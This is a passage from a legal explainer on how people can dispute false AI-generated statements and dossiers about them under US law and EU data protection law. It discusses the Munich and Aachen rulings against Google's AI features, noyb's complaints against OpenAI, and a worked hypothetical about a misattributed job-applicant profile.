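People can ask to see their records and to have errors amended. The agency has ten working days to acknowledge an amendment request, after which it must promptly correct the record or explain its refusal. If an internal review upholds the refusal, the person can add a statement of disagreement to the file and sue. Damages are harder to get because they require an intentional or wilful violation and, since Supreme Court rulings in 2004 and 2012, a provable financial loss.

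Agencies can exempt many law enforcement files from the Act's access and amendment rules, and most of the Act doesn't apply to state and local police. An official who reads a chatbot's answer on a screen and files nothing probably hasn't created a record that the Act covers. But an agency can't avoid the Act's duties by hiring a contractor, because they extend to a system of records that the contractor runs on the agency's behalf.

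In the EU, the GDPR applies to most public authorities. Police, prosecutors and prison services instead follow the 2016 Law Enforcement Directive when they prevent, investigate, prosecute or punish crime, and each member state implements the directive through its own law. These authorities must distinguish, as far as possible, facts from personal assessments, and suspects from convicted people, victims and witnesses. These rules are hard to meet in an AI-written dossier because a model tends to write its guesses and its findings in the same tone.

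The directive also requires authorities to check the quality of data before passing it on, as far as practicable, and to tell recipients without delay if it proves wrong. A person can demand that an authority correct errors in their data. If nobody can establish whether a contested statement is true, the authority must restrict its use. To protect an investigation, an authority may refuse to reveal what it holds, but the person can then ask the data protection supervisor to check the file. A decision that seriously affects someone can't rest on automated processing alone unless a law permits it and gives the person at least the right to have a human intervene.

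### The Munich ruling

Private providers often say a false statement isn't theirs because it came from the web or because a user asked for it. The Munich Regional Court I rejected the argument about the web on 28 May 2026, in case 26 O 869/26 (LG München I, 2026). The case concerns two related publishers of books and magazines that sell through the online shop Verlagshaus24.

Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the shop's name. On 20 January 2026, that search produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". According to the overview, the shop had a reputation for dubious business practices, lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge and often changed its name. A second overview, on 26 January, added the accusation that it billed for services after supposed telephone calls. Google's system had attributed other companies' conduct to the publishers.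 Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that was about one of those companies and didn't mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyer wrote to Google on 2 February by letter and email. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and pointed to an online form, so the lawyer resubmitted the complaint there. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text. On 24 February Google asked for further information. At some point the overview changed and included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company. Google told the court that the notices hadn't shown an obvious violation, since it had no way of knowing whether the companies were connected.

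German law lets people demand that someone stop interfering with their rights, even if that person was not at fault. It distinguishes direct interferers from indirect ones, and in 2018 the Federal Court of Justice treated search engines as indirect interferers, which must act only after a specific notice of an obvious violation. The court reasoned that people can't use the internet sensibly without search engines, and that a search engine can't investigate websites whose authors it doesn't know.

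The Munich judges found that neither reason applied to AI Overviews. Ordinary links already make the web usable, so the summary is a convenience. Google could also have compared the overview with the pages behind it without contacting anyone. The judges concluded that the text was Google's own statement and that Google was a direct interferer. They relied on the overview's own wording and structure, and above all on claims in it that appeared on none of the linked pages.

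They were also concerned that if Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would answer for a false claim that took some investigation to disprove. The publishers couldn't sue the websites, which had never said anything false about them.

The hosting protection in the EU's Digital Services Act failed for a similar reason. It shields companies that store information supplied by their users, but Google had composed this text itself. The Act also leaves national courts free to order a host to end a violation. The EU's Court of Justice had already narrowed the protection in December 2025, when it held in *Russmedia* that an online marketplace couldn't use the hosting rules to avoid its GDPR duties over a fake advertisement about a real woman.

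Google's lawyers argued at the hearing that users know not to trust AI text blindly and can follow the links. The judges accepted that users can check, but held that this doesn't excuse the statement. German press law has long protected people against headlines that are false when read alone, because many readers see only the front page. The overview also made a complete statement on its own, and the judges saw no warning in it that the content might be unreliable. They added that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone had to verify every link.

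The publishers won only part of their case. The court required Google to show that factual claims were true if they seriously damaged a reputation, and complaints from unknown customers on review sites weren't enough. But the judges didn't consider the claim about cooperating with a debt collector damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publishers had offered no evidence against it. The judges also refused to ban a statement about selling subscriptions in a dubious way, which they regarded as a conclusion readers might draw. That seems generous to Google, because the first overview, reproduced in the judgment, ends with a warning about a known scheme for selling subscriptions this way.

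Google also argued that the offending text no longer appeared. The judges replied that the company hadn't signed an undertaking with a penalty attached, and that nobody could rule out the text appearing again. They threatened fines of up to €250,000 per violation and made Google pay 80% of the court costs. The ruling is an interim injunction, so it awards no damages. It also doesn't decide whether a provider must check its answers before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained twice.

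### How far the ruling reaches

Google is appealing, according to Nieuws.nl's *Google gaat in beroep tegen Duitse AI-aansprakelijkheid* (2026), and the appeal appears to be still pending. It can go no further than the Higher Regional Court in Munich, because German procedure doesn't allow a final appeal to the Federal Court of Justice in interim cases. That court may reach the underlying question by another route. The Higher Regional Court in Hamm has allowed an appeal in a competition case about AI-generated statements, as Vetrugno notes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*

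A court in Aachen has since applied the Munich reasoning to an individual. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a doctor who had been a professor at a university hospital until June 2026. On 28 August a colleague told him what Google's AI Mode, which answers questions in full text, produced for a search combining his name with the German word for being released from duties. The answer attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which involved another former professor.

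The doctor wrote to Google that day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's warning on 15 September also failed. On 24 September the court banned the statements, accepting the doctor's sworn statement as sufficient evidence for an urgent order. The order came less than four weeks after the colleague's tip, fast enough to matter to someone looking for work.

The Aachen judges said Google would have discovered the error if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. I would not base a complaints procedure on that, because a model can accept a false objection as easily as it can make up an accusation. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich judges proposed, is a more reliable check.

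The Berlin Regional Court II reached the opposite conclusion on 1 June 2026. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected that AI Overviews and AI Mode named its brands when users asked for cheap imitations. The judges rejected the claim because Google neither steered the content of the text nor presented it as part of its own commercial communication. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* reports that the judges also expected an average user to recognise the text as a collection of information from other sites.

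The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggest. Under EU trademark law, the test is whether a company uses a brand in its own commercial communication, not whether it spread a falsehood. In Berlin, the overviews summarised comparisons that other websites had made, and the perfume company expressly said its case didn't concern a failure to act on a notice. In Munich, the system made a connection that appeared on no website. A provider whose profile accurately repeats a false newspaper report would therefore have a better argument than one whose system attached the report to the wrong person.

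According to PPC Land, a trade publication, a Frankfurt court accepted in September 2025 that a false AI Overview could be unlawful, but dismissed a surgeon's case because the summary wasn't ultimately false.

### The argument that the user is the publisher

Another defence is that whoever typed the prompt is responsible. OpenAI used it against Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host who ChatGPT had falsely said was accused of embezzlement. The company argued that ChatGPT helps people write drafts, that its terms give users ownership of the text, and that nothing is published until a user decides to publish it.

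The argument for holding the user responsible has some force. The user chooses the question, knows what the answer is for, and decides whether to pass it on. People don't sue the maker of a word processor over a letter someone wrote with it. A company that answers millions of questions a day also can't have someone read each answer first.

Comparing an AI system to a word processor makes much more sense for a chatbot helping with a novel than for an AI Overview, which Google places above the results for people who only wanted to search. Unlike a word processor, an AI system can insert a criminal conviction that the user never typed. People ask who somebody is because they don't know, so they are readers of the answer, and a recruiter can reject an applicant after reading it once.

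A Munich copyright ruling, LG München I (2025), suggests a reasonable way to divide responsibility between provider and user. The court held a language model's operators responsible for infringing output because they control how it is produced. A user who provokes the output can take over that control, but not with simple prompts. An appeal is listed. Applied to dossiers, the ruling would leave the provider responsible for its answer to "Who is Dana Weber?" and shift responsibility to someone who spends an hour coaxing a chatbot into accusing her of a crime. "Any red flags?" falls between the two, but I think it is closer to the simple question because the user has supplied no accusation.

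Holding the provider responsible doesn't release the people who use its answer from responsibility. A journalist who prints the answer makes a new publication, and an employer who relies on it makes its own decision.

### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 is the main reason American websites are rarely liable for what their users write. Courts may not treat the provider or user of an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A forum therefore isn't liable for a member's libel, even after a complaint, but it is liable for libel by its own staff.

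Section 230 protects providers from liability for information that comes from "another", and it is hard to decide whether a chatbot's answer does. A provider can argue that a language model only rearranges what other people wrote, at the request of yet another person. The best precedent for this view is *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, which the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit decided in 2016. Colin O'Kroley had found a Google search result in which words about indecency with a child ran straight into the name of his unrelated lawsuit. The two cases were next to each other in a legal publication, and Google's automatic excerpt had left out the text between them. The judges held that Section 230 protected Google because it had shortened someone else's text without adding to it.

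A language model given the same page might write that O'Kroley had been convicted of indecency with a child. Courts ask whether a company materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful, and here the company's system would have supplied the whole falsehood. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-generated content goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's material, so Section 230 would not protect it, though his remark isn't binding. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, the two legislators who wrote the law, have also said that it doesn't cover generative AI.

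Who is accountable probably depends on the kind of error. A false claim quoted word for word from a web page still looks like someone else's information, whereas a claim the model made up has no other author. Summaries are harder to judge because the facts may come from a website and the mistake from the model.

The Fourth Circuit appeals court's 2022 decision in *Henderson v. Source for Public Data* is the closest precedent for summaries in dossiers. Public Data collected court and other public records, reformatted them and sold access to them, including for background checks. One plaintiff, Robert McBride, alleged that a report for an employer listed criminal charges without showing that prosecutors had dropped some of them. The lower court dismissed the case under Section 230, but the appeals court reversed the dismissal.

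The judges divided the claims under the Fair Credit Reporting Act into two groups. The first concerned duties such as giving people a copy of their file. Section 230 can't block these claims because the duties don't depend on whether the content is improper, so the claims don't treat the company as a publisher. The claims about inaccuracy did treat Public Data as a publisher, but the plaintiffs had alleged that the company removed the outcomes of cases and replaced details of the charges with its own summaries. If so, it had helped to create the inaccuracy.

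The court was deciding only whether the case could proceed, so it took these allegations as true. Its ruling binds federal courts in just five states. But a language model also replaces records with its own shorter text when it compiles a profile, and a service that does this for employers will have trouble claiming that it merely passes along other people's information.

Section 230 also protects users. If the AI company is the author of a false answer, someone who reposts it online is passing on another's information and may be immune. The person described could then sue the company but not the poster, even if the poster spread the answer to thousands of people. California's Supreme Court applied this protection in 2006 to a woman who had reposted someone else's article. The protection would not cover printing the answer in a newspaper or repeating it in a job interview.

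In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230, but it didn't become law. Since then, Congress doesn't appear to have passed a law that settles whether Section 230 covers generative AI, and no federal appeals court seems to have decided the question. OpenAI didn't rely on Section 230 when Walters sued it, which suggests that its lawyers weren't confident in that defense.

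### Who answers for Dana Weber's profile

Suppose a friend at the hospital tells Dana Weber about the profile. The profiling service is the provider and wrote the text. The recruiter, as the user, only ordered it, so the argument that the user is the real publisher is weak here. But only the recruiter controls the hiring decision, so Weber should write to the recruiter first to ask for a copy of the profile and a delay in the decision.

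If she lives in Germany, she can use the GDPR and the law the Munich and Aachen courts applied. The claims that she belongs to an extremist group and has a fraud conviction are factual and damaging, so the service would have to prove them. A court might treat her supposed opinion about the refugee hostel like the debt collector claim in Munich, and she would then have to disprove it with her own report of the council meeting. The label "far right" is closer to an opinion, but the Munich judges gave little protection to an opinion based on false facts. The newspaper that wrote about the other Dana Weber and the one that printed her own report have nothing to correct.

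If she lives in the US, the Fair Credit Reporting Act is the obvious place to start because the profile was meant for hiring. Within the Fourth Circuit, *Henderson* weakens any Section 230 defense the service raises. If the hospital belongs to the Department of Veterans Affairs, a federal agency, she can ask the department to amend the profile under the Privacy Act once it is filed under her name. She can also object to the entries about her politics, whether or not they are accurate.

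## Getting a dossier corrected under European data protection law

The GDPR gives people rights against every controller that holds data about them, and they can use these rights for free and without a lawyer. A commercial profile usually has at least two controllers, the service that wrote it and the employer that ordered it. Each holds its own copy, so a person who wants the profile corrected needs to write to all of them.

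### What to ask for

A person can make all the requests below in one letter, but it is safer to ask for access before erasure. If the controller deletes the profile without first sending a copy, the best evidence of what it contained is lost.

| Right | What the person can demand | Usual grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | A copy of the data, with its source and recipients | Other people's rights, trade secrets |
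| Rectification (Article 16) | Correction of inaccurate data, completion of incomplete data | The controller considers the statement true, or an opinion |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Deletion of data the controller has no right to keep | Freedom of expression, a legal duty to keep the data, legal claims |
| Restriction (Article 18) | A halt to using the data while the controller checks them | The controller needs the data for a legal claim or to protect someone else |
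| Notice (Article 19) | A message about the correction, erasure or restriction to everyone who received the data | Impossible, or out of proportion to the benefit |

The controller has one month to act on a request and report back. It can take two more months if the requests are complex or numerous, but it must explain the delay within the first month. If it refuses, it must give its reasons within that first month and tell the person that they can complain or sue. It can refuse a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive, but it has the burden of proof. It can ask for more proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts about who is writing. Whitebridge's demand for a qualified electronic signature is hard to reconcile with that rule, unless the company had a specific reason to doubt the two people who wrote to it.

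In response to an access request, the controller has to disclose the text of the profile and whatever it knows about where the data came from. The source information is often the most useful part of the reply, because a link to an article about somebody else shows that the profile mixes up two people, and an admission that there is no source suggests that the claim was fabricated. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can also learn the names of the recipients where the controller knows them, so "business customers" isn't a sufficient answer. In another case that year, about a German dental patient considering a malpractice claim, the court ruled that people don't have to explain why they want a copy of their data.

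Someone who asks for rectification has to supply evidence, and how much depends on whether they want the old statement replaced or only deleted. Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled in 2022 that a man who wanted a different date of birth in the population register had to prove the new date. Deletion is usually easier to obtain because the person has to show only that the old statement is wrong. The controller can't rely only on the person to supply proof, since Article 5(2) makes it responsible for showing that its data comply with the GDPR's principles, including accuracy.

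Article 16 also lets people add their own statement to an incomplete record. This helps when a profile is true but misleading, for example because it mentions a criminal charge but omits that prosecutors dropped it.

Restriction is the most useful right for someone in the middle of a job application. To obtain it, the person only has to dispute the accuracy of the data. While the controller checks, it may store the data but generally can't use them without the person's consent. It must tell the person before it lifts the restriction. An employer that receives such a request should therefore put the profile aside until it has checked the disputed statements. For a chatbot provider, the equivalent would be to withhold the disputed statement from new answers.

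Notifying recipients of a correction under Article 19 is easy for a service that sells reports, because it knows its customers. A chatbot provider could argue that writing to every account that received a false statement takes disproportionate effort. That argument is weaker for a serious error, such as an invented murder, than for a minor one, such as a wrong birthday.

### What counts as accurate

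Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Controllers must take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that are inaccurate "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". Because accuracy is judged against purpose, the same sentence can be accurate in one file and inaccurate in another.

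The Court of Justice applied the idea to opinions in *Nowak* (C-434/16) in 2017. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted to see his marked script. The judges held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data, because information about a person can be subjective as well as objective. He couldn't use data protection law to correct his wrong answers, since a script is meant to record what the candidate knew on the day. But the judges added that a script would be inaccurate if somebody had mistakenly put another candidate's answers under his name. *Nowak* concerned the directive that the GDPR replaced, but the accuracy rule was nearly the same. The mixed-up script is the closest the Court has come to a profile that gives one Dana Weber the other's past.

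The judges also mentioned comments that fail to record the examiner's actual assessment. It follows that an opinion about someone is accurate if it faithfully records what somebody thought. That test is a bad fit for a label written by a model, because nobody held the opinion. A recruiter buys a profile to learn about the applicant, so for that purpose a label such as "dangerous political content" is accurate only if it is true of the applicant. Whitebridge could argue that the label accurately records what its software produced, which would be a good answer if the record were an engineer's test log.

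A claim that someone holds an opinion, however, is a statement of fact about that person. For example, "Dana Weber wants the hostel closed" is false if Weber does not want that.

*TU and RE v Google* (C-460/20), decided in 2022, concerns what people must prove to have search results removed. A couple involved in a group of investment companies asked Google to remove links to articles criticising their business, saying the articles contained false claims. Google replied that it couldn't tell whether the articles were accurate. The judges ruled that the couple had to show that a significant part of the articles was manifestly inaccurate. They had to provide only the evidence they could reasonably be expected to find, and they didn't have to win a case against the website first. Google had no duty to investigate, but if it knew that an authority or court was examining an article's accuracy,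 it had to warn users.

The Court was lenient with Google because a search engine links to other people's pages. A provider that writes the text itself has a weaker claim to that leniency, for the reasons the Munich judges gave about AI Overviews.

*Deldits* (C-247/23) limits the proof a controller can demand. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), an Iranian received refugee status in Hungary in 2014 on the basis of medical certificates showing a male gender identity, but the asylum register recorded the refugee as female. The Hungarian authorities refused to change the entry without proof of surgery. According to the legal publisher Lexxion, the judges reasoned that if the register recorded gender to identify the person, the relevant fact was the gender the person lived in. The authority could ask for reasonable evidence but could not require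 surgery. By the same reasoning, a profiling service that refuses to delete an invented conviction until the person obtains a court judgment is probably demanding too much proof.

### Probabilities and invented facts

The statement "Our software puts the chance that this person votes conservative at 60%" can be accurate even if the person doesn't vote conservative, because it describes an estimate. The label "conservative" would describe the person. Britain's data protection authority, the ICO, advises organisations to label inferences as inferences so that nobody takes them for facts. This would also make a profile more useful to the recruiter.

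Chatbot companies can try to take the argument further by claiming that a language model exists to produce plausible text, and that a false birthday is accurate enough for that purpose if users are warned that the text may be wrong. In a May 2024 report on ChatGPT, a taskforce of European data protection authorities accepted that OpenAI's purpose in training the model wasn't necessarily to provide correct facts. But it found that users are likely to take answers about people as true, and concluded that warnings are helpful but don't satisfy the accuracy rule on their own. The taskforce was right to look at how people use the product, because a company that encourages people to ask questions can hardly claim that they don't want correct answers.

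An even earlier objection is that a false statement may not be personal data at all. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argues that this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. The distinction works well at the extremes. A fairy tale in which Max Schrems slays a dragon needs no correction, but a made-up prison sentence attributed to someone by full name does. Falsity alone can't stop a statement from being personal data, because Article 16 would then have nothing to correct.

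### Guessed politics

Article 9 bans processing data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, health, sexual orientation and a few other traits, with a limited list of exceptions. These include cases where the person has given explicit consent or has "manifestly" made the data public.

In 2022 the Court of Justice extended the ban to information that can be deduced from other data. Case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian law that required people who ran publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including their partner's name, for an ethics commission to publish online. The court held that publishing a partner's name processes data about sexual orientation, because readers can infer it from the name. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, it added that the ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct,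 and whether or not the company was looking for it. In 2024 it treated online pharmacy orders as health data, even though the customers might have been buying for someone else.

Together these rulings help anyone whose profile gives them the wrong politics. They can object that the service had no right to guess, and have the label erased under Article 17 as unlawfully processed data. This way they don't need to reveal their real politics, as they would if they disputed the guess's accuracy. The service would have to show that an exception applies. It might argue that the accounts a person follows are public, but following an account isn't the same as making a political opinion public, particularly for a journalist who follows all sides for work.

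The rulings have critics, because almost any fact about a person can reveal something sensitive to somebody willing to guess. A court may hesitate to apply the ban to every surname and postcode. But a profile that prints "far right" next to a name already contains the sensitive inference.

### The journalism exemption

Article 85 requires member states to make exceptions for journalism and for academic, artistic and literary expression. The national rules differ greatly. German law exempts newspapers from most of the rights in the table above, and people harmed by an article rely on press law instead. Austria's Constitutional Court struck down its broad exemption in 2022, and parliament replaced it. In Sweden, databases with a publishing certificate have constitutional protection, and websites that sell access to people's court records have relied on it. That protection is being challenged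 in court.

The Swedish sites show how a dossier seller could try to claim the journalism exemption by presenting itself as a publisher. In a 2019 case about a man who filmed a video in a Latvian police station and posted it on YouTube, the Court of Justice held that people who aren't professional journalists can do journalism, but that not everything posted online qualifies. The aim has to be to inform the public. A company that sells a profile to one recruiter isn't doing that, so the exemption should rarely help it. The exemption does protect the newspaper whose article the service misread.

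### Complaints, courts and compensation

Under Article 77, anyone can complain for free to the data protection authority where they live or work, or where the breach happened. If the company operates in several EU countries, the authority in the country of its main establishment takes the lead. For many American technology companies, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026) reports that contacts to the commission rose by 45% in 2025 and were 60% above their 2024 level in the first months of 2026, largely because people now write their complaints with language models.

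An authority can order a correction or a temporary ban on processing, and it can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If it doesn't handle a complaint or gives no update for three months, the person can take it to court under Article 78. The person can also have an organisation act for them. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, published a decision overturning the Belgian authority's dismissal of a complaint about cookie banners, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints* (2026). The Belgian authority had dismissed the complaint because the privacy group noyb was clearly behind it. From April 2027, a new EU regulation will normally limit cross-border investigations to 15 months.

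Suing the company is often quicker than complaining to an authority, and Article 79 lets people do both. They can sue in the country where they live. The doctor in Aachen got a court order banning the false statements in under four weeks, but under German civil law rather than the GDPR. The Court of Justice held in September 2025 that the GDPR itself doesn't give people a right to an order against future breaches, though countries may provide one, as Germany does. That case was brought by a job applicant after a bank sent details of the applicant's salary negotiations to the wrong person.

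Article 82 lets people claim compensation for financial and non-financial harm. In the leading case, the Austrian postal company, Österreichische Post, had used an algorithm to predict which parties people were likely to support, and had estimated that one man had a strong affinity with one of them. It hadn't passed this on to anyone, but he felt insulted and exposed, and sued for €1,000. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a breach alone doesn't entitle anyone to money. The person has to prove harm, though it doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. Annoyance or fear can be enough if the person really suffered it.

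The company avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the harm. Awards are usually small. The Court has accepted that an apology can be full compensation, in a case brought by a Latvian motoring journalist whom a public agency had imitated in a video without permission. Compensation for a lost job is far higher, but the applicant has to prove that they lost it because of the profile.

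### noyb's complaints against OpenAI

No European authority appears to have decided yet how Article 5(1)(d) applies to a false chatbot answer about a named person. In April 2023 the Italian authority, which had temporarily stopped ChatGPT in Italy, ordered OpenAI to let people correct false information about themselves or, if that was technically impossible, have it deleted. OpenAI created a way to request deletion and said that it couldn't correct answers. That August the researcher Łukasz Olejnik filed a complaint about ChatGPT in Poland, based partly on the principles of lawfulness and fairness (Gawronski, 2023, *Complaint against unlawful processing of personal data*).

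The complaint over Max Schrems's date of birth followed on 29 April 2024. A date of birth makes a good test because it has only one correct value. OpenAI told him that it couldn't correct the date and could only block certain prompts, according to heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Blocking would have hidden other information about him too. The complaint also covered access, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed which data had led to the false date or where they came from, according to Fortune.

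Article 16 of the GDPR contains no exception for controllers whose technology makes correction difficult. OpenAI's position had some basis, because a language model has no birthday field to edit, and a filter that catches every way of asking for one date is hard to build. noyb argued that a company that can't make its product comply with the law shouldn't use it to produce data about people.

noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* is a log of what happened next. In May 2024 the Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement and announced that it would otherwise send the case to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European headquarters. In June OpenAI answered the access request, incompletely in noyb's view. In September the Austrians concluded that the case wasn't theirs alone, and in January 2025 it reached a complaints unit at the DPC. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed the case as pending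 in October 2026, two and a half years after Schrems had complained about a single date.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint concerns a much worse error. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two sons, aged 7 and 10, who were found in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, that he had tried to kill a third, and that he had been sentenced to 21 years in prison. According to the complaint that noyb (2025) filed with the Norwegian authority on 20 March 2025, nobody has ever accused him of a crime. But the answer gave his home town and the number of his sons correctly, and the age gap between the boys was close to the real one. When he complained to OpenAI, it sent him a standard reply.

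noyb based the complaint on the accuracy principle alone. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model, that is, train it further so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary limit on processing his data and suggested a fine. By then ChatGPT no longer told the story, which noyb put down to its new web search. The original conversation still existed, however, and search fixes the answer only as long as the system actually searches.

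noyb tried to keep the case out of Ireland. It named OpenAI's American company as the controller and argued that the Dublin office, for which it found 22 employees on LinkedIn, mostly did sales. It didn't work. The case went to the DPC by June 2025, and in late November 2026 noyb still listed it as pending.

### Whether a trained model contains personal data

The rights to correction and erasure may apply to a model's weights if the weights contain personal data. Otherwise, those rights cover only the system's inputs and outputs. European authorities have disagreed about whether weights contain personal data since July 2024, when Hamburg's data protection authority published a discussion paper arguing that a language model stores no personal data.

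The Hamburg authority concluded that storing a model isn't processing personal data, and that breaking the law during training doesn't make later use of the model illegal. It reasoned that software splits text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, so even a name may become several pieces. The model's weights reflect only statistical relations between tokens. No single weight refers to anyone, and the authority found that the stored numbers lack the link to a particular person that the Court of Justice requires for data to be personal. Researchers can sometimes extract training text from a model, but the authority thought this usually takes more effort than anyone is reasonably likely to spend.

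The EDPB took a different view in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December at the DPC's request. A model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and authorities have to examine each one. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training text, or that ordinary questions will bring out such data, even by accident. The developer has to document this. If a company trained a model unlawfully, an authority may order it to delete part of the training data or, as a last resort, the model itself.

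The Hamburg paper's argument about tokens is its weaker part. A hard disk also stores a name as numbers, and what matters is whether someone can get the name back. In the 2025 copyright case, the Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics because simple prompts reproduced them. Copyright law and data protection law apply different tests, but the finding contradicts the idea that weights can't hold specific content. A chatbot that gives a senator's correct birthday without searching will also have trouble passing the EDPB's second test. Hamburg's argument is stronger for people who appear once in a trillion words of training data, because there may be nothing about them to extract.

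This dispute matters less to the person described than it seems. The Hamburg authority agrees that people can demand access, correction and erasure for a system's answers, and the harm comes from false answers. The EDPB's tests are also limited, as Holmen's case shows. They concern personal data from the training text, and no training text described a murder by Holmen, so the model could pass both tests and still invent it again.

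The dispute over whether a model's weights hold personal data matters more in three situations. An authority that wants to order changes to the weights needs the EDPB's view, or at least can justify the order much more easily with it. The same is true for someone complaining about a model that other companies have downloaded, because under the Hamburg view a company that merely stores a copy has no data protection duties for it. The dispute also affects which remedies a provider can offer. If the weights hold no personal data, the provider need only use an output filter that reliably suppresses the falsehood. If they do, it may have to remove the information from the model by unlearning, which is harder to do and to check.

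### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The part on the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the part on data protection is still a proposal, so none of the rights described above has changed. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can start when the European Parliament agrees on its own position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

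White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data. Three other proposals could affect corrections.

A new Article 88bis would let companies develop and operate AI without consent, on the basis of a "legitimate interest". noyb's *AI* (2026) calls this a "digital expropriation" and considers the safeguards empty because they already apply to all processing. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) is less critical, because companies would still have to weigh their interest against that of the people concerned, who could object. However, the right to object is weak in practice because, according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution from a trained model.

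Under a special rule for sensitive data that end up in training text by accident, a company that finds such data would have to delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers. Blocking sensitive data that can't be deleted, which is close to what OpenAI offered Schrems, could then be lawful. It is doubtful that the rule would excuse a political label that a system infers, because that label was never stray training data.

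Companies could also find it easier to refuse access requests. The Commission wanted to let them refuse requests made for purposes other than data protection. Cornelißen reports that the member states also want to make it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests, though it is unclear how far this would go. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that warns of weaker rights for all workers in the EU, and notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights. A rejected applicant who wants to know what a profile contained is in a similar position. Under the Commission's wording, an employer could object that the applicant is preparing a lawsuit, a purpose that the dental patient's case now allows.

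### Correcting Dana Weber's profile

Suppose Weber lives in Germany and the service is based in the EU. On the day her friend tells her about the profile, she writes to the hospital and the service. She asks each of them for access to her data, disputes the four statements and demands that they restrict use of the profile until they have checked it. She doesn't ask for erasure yet.

| False statement | What access should show | Her evidence | What to demand |
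|---|---|---|---|
| She belongs to an extremist group | An article about the other Dana Weber | Proof that she lived and worked elsewhere at the time | Erasure from her profile |
| She wants the hostel closed | Her own report of the council meeting | The report, which names the speaker | Erasure, or a correction that she reported someone else's words |
| She is on the far right | The two statements above and a list of accounts | None about her politics | Erasure, because Article 9 bans the guess |
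| A court convicted her of fraud | No source | A certificate showing a clean record | Erasure |

The supposed opinion about the hostel is also a political opinion, so she can rely on Article 9 there too. Article 10 allows companies to process data about convictions only where a law permits it, and a service that can't identify a conviction will struggle to show that one does. If the service objects that it can't show her an article about another person, it can black out the details that concern only the other Dana Weber.

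She should ask for the political label and any score that depends on it to be deleted, because they may remain even after the service corrects the two false statements behind them. She should also ask what the service will do when the next customer orders a report on her, because a corrected file is of little use if the agent searches the web again and finds the same article.

The hospital's copy is more complicated. The recruiter may want to keep the application file for some months in case Weber sues for discrimination, and Article 17 allows that. The profile's contents are false, but like the wrong answers in Nowak's exam, they are accurate as a record, in this case of what the recruiter read. Keeping the profile also helps Weber, since it is her main evidence. Under Article 18 she can demand that the hospital store it without using it, and under Article 16 she can have her own statement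 attached. Under *Nowak*, the recruiter's notes about her are also her personal data, so her access request covers them.

The deadlines are the weak point. If she writes on 1 March, the hospital can take until 1 April to reply, or until 1 June if the case is complex, and it may have hired someone by then. The GDPR also requires restriction "without undue delay", but it has no emergency procedure for someone with a job interview next week. She would have to go to a German court for that, and she would need a friend at the hospital to tell her about the dossier in time.

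## Disputing a dossier under the Fair Credit Reporting Act

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers only certain reports from certain businesses, while the GDPR applies to almost any company that handles information about people. But the Act gives people in the reports it covers some protections that the GDPR doesn't. An employer has to give someone a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. The company that sold the report has 30 days to check a disputed entry. A company that wilfully violates the Act can owe each affected person at least $100, even if nobody can prove a loss.

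Congress passed the Act in 1970 with dossiers in mind. Its sponsor, Senator William Proxmire, described a company whose files on 45 million people covered their drinking, marriages and morals, based mostly on what their neighbours said. Kistler and Bhaumik (2026) retell this history in their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* to persuade a court to apply the Act to Eightfold's software, which scores job applicants.

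### What makes a dossier a consumer report

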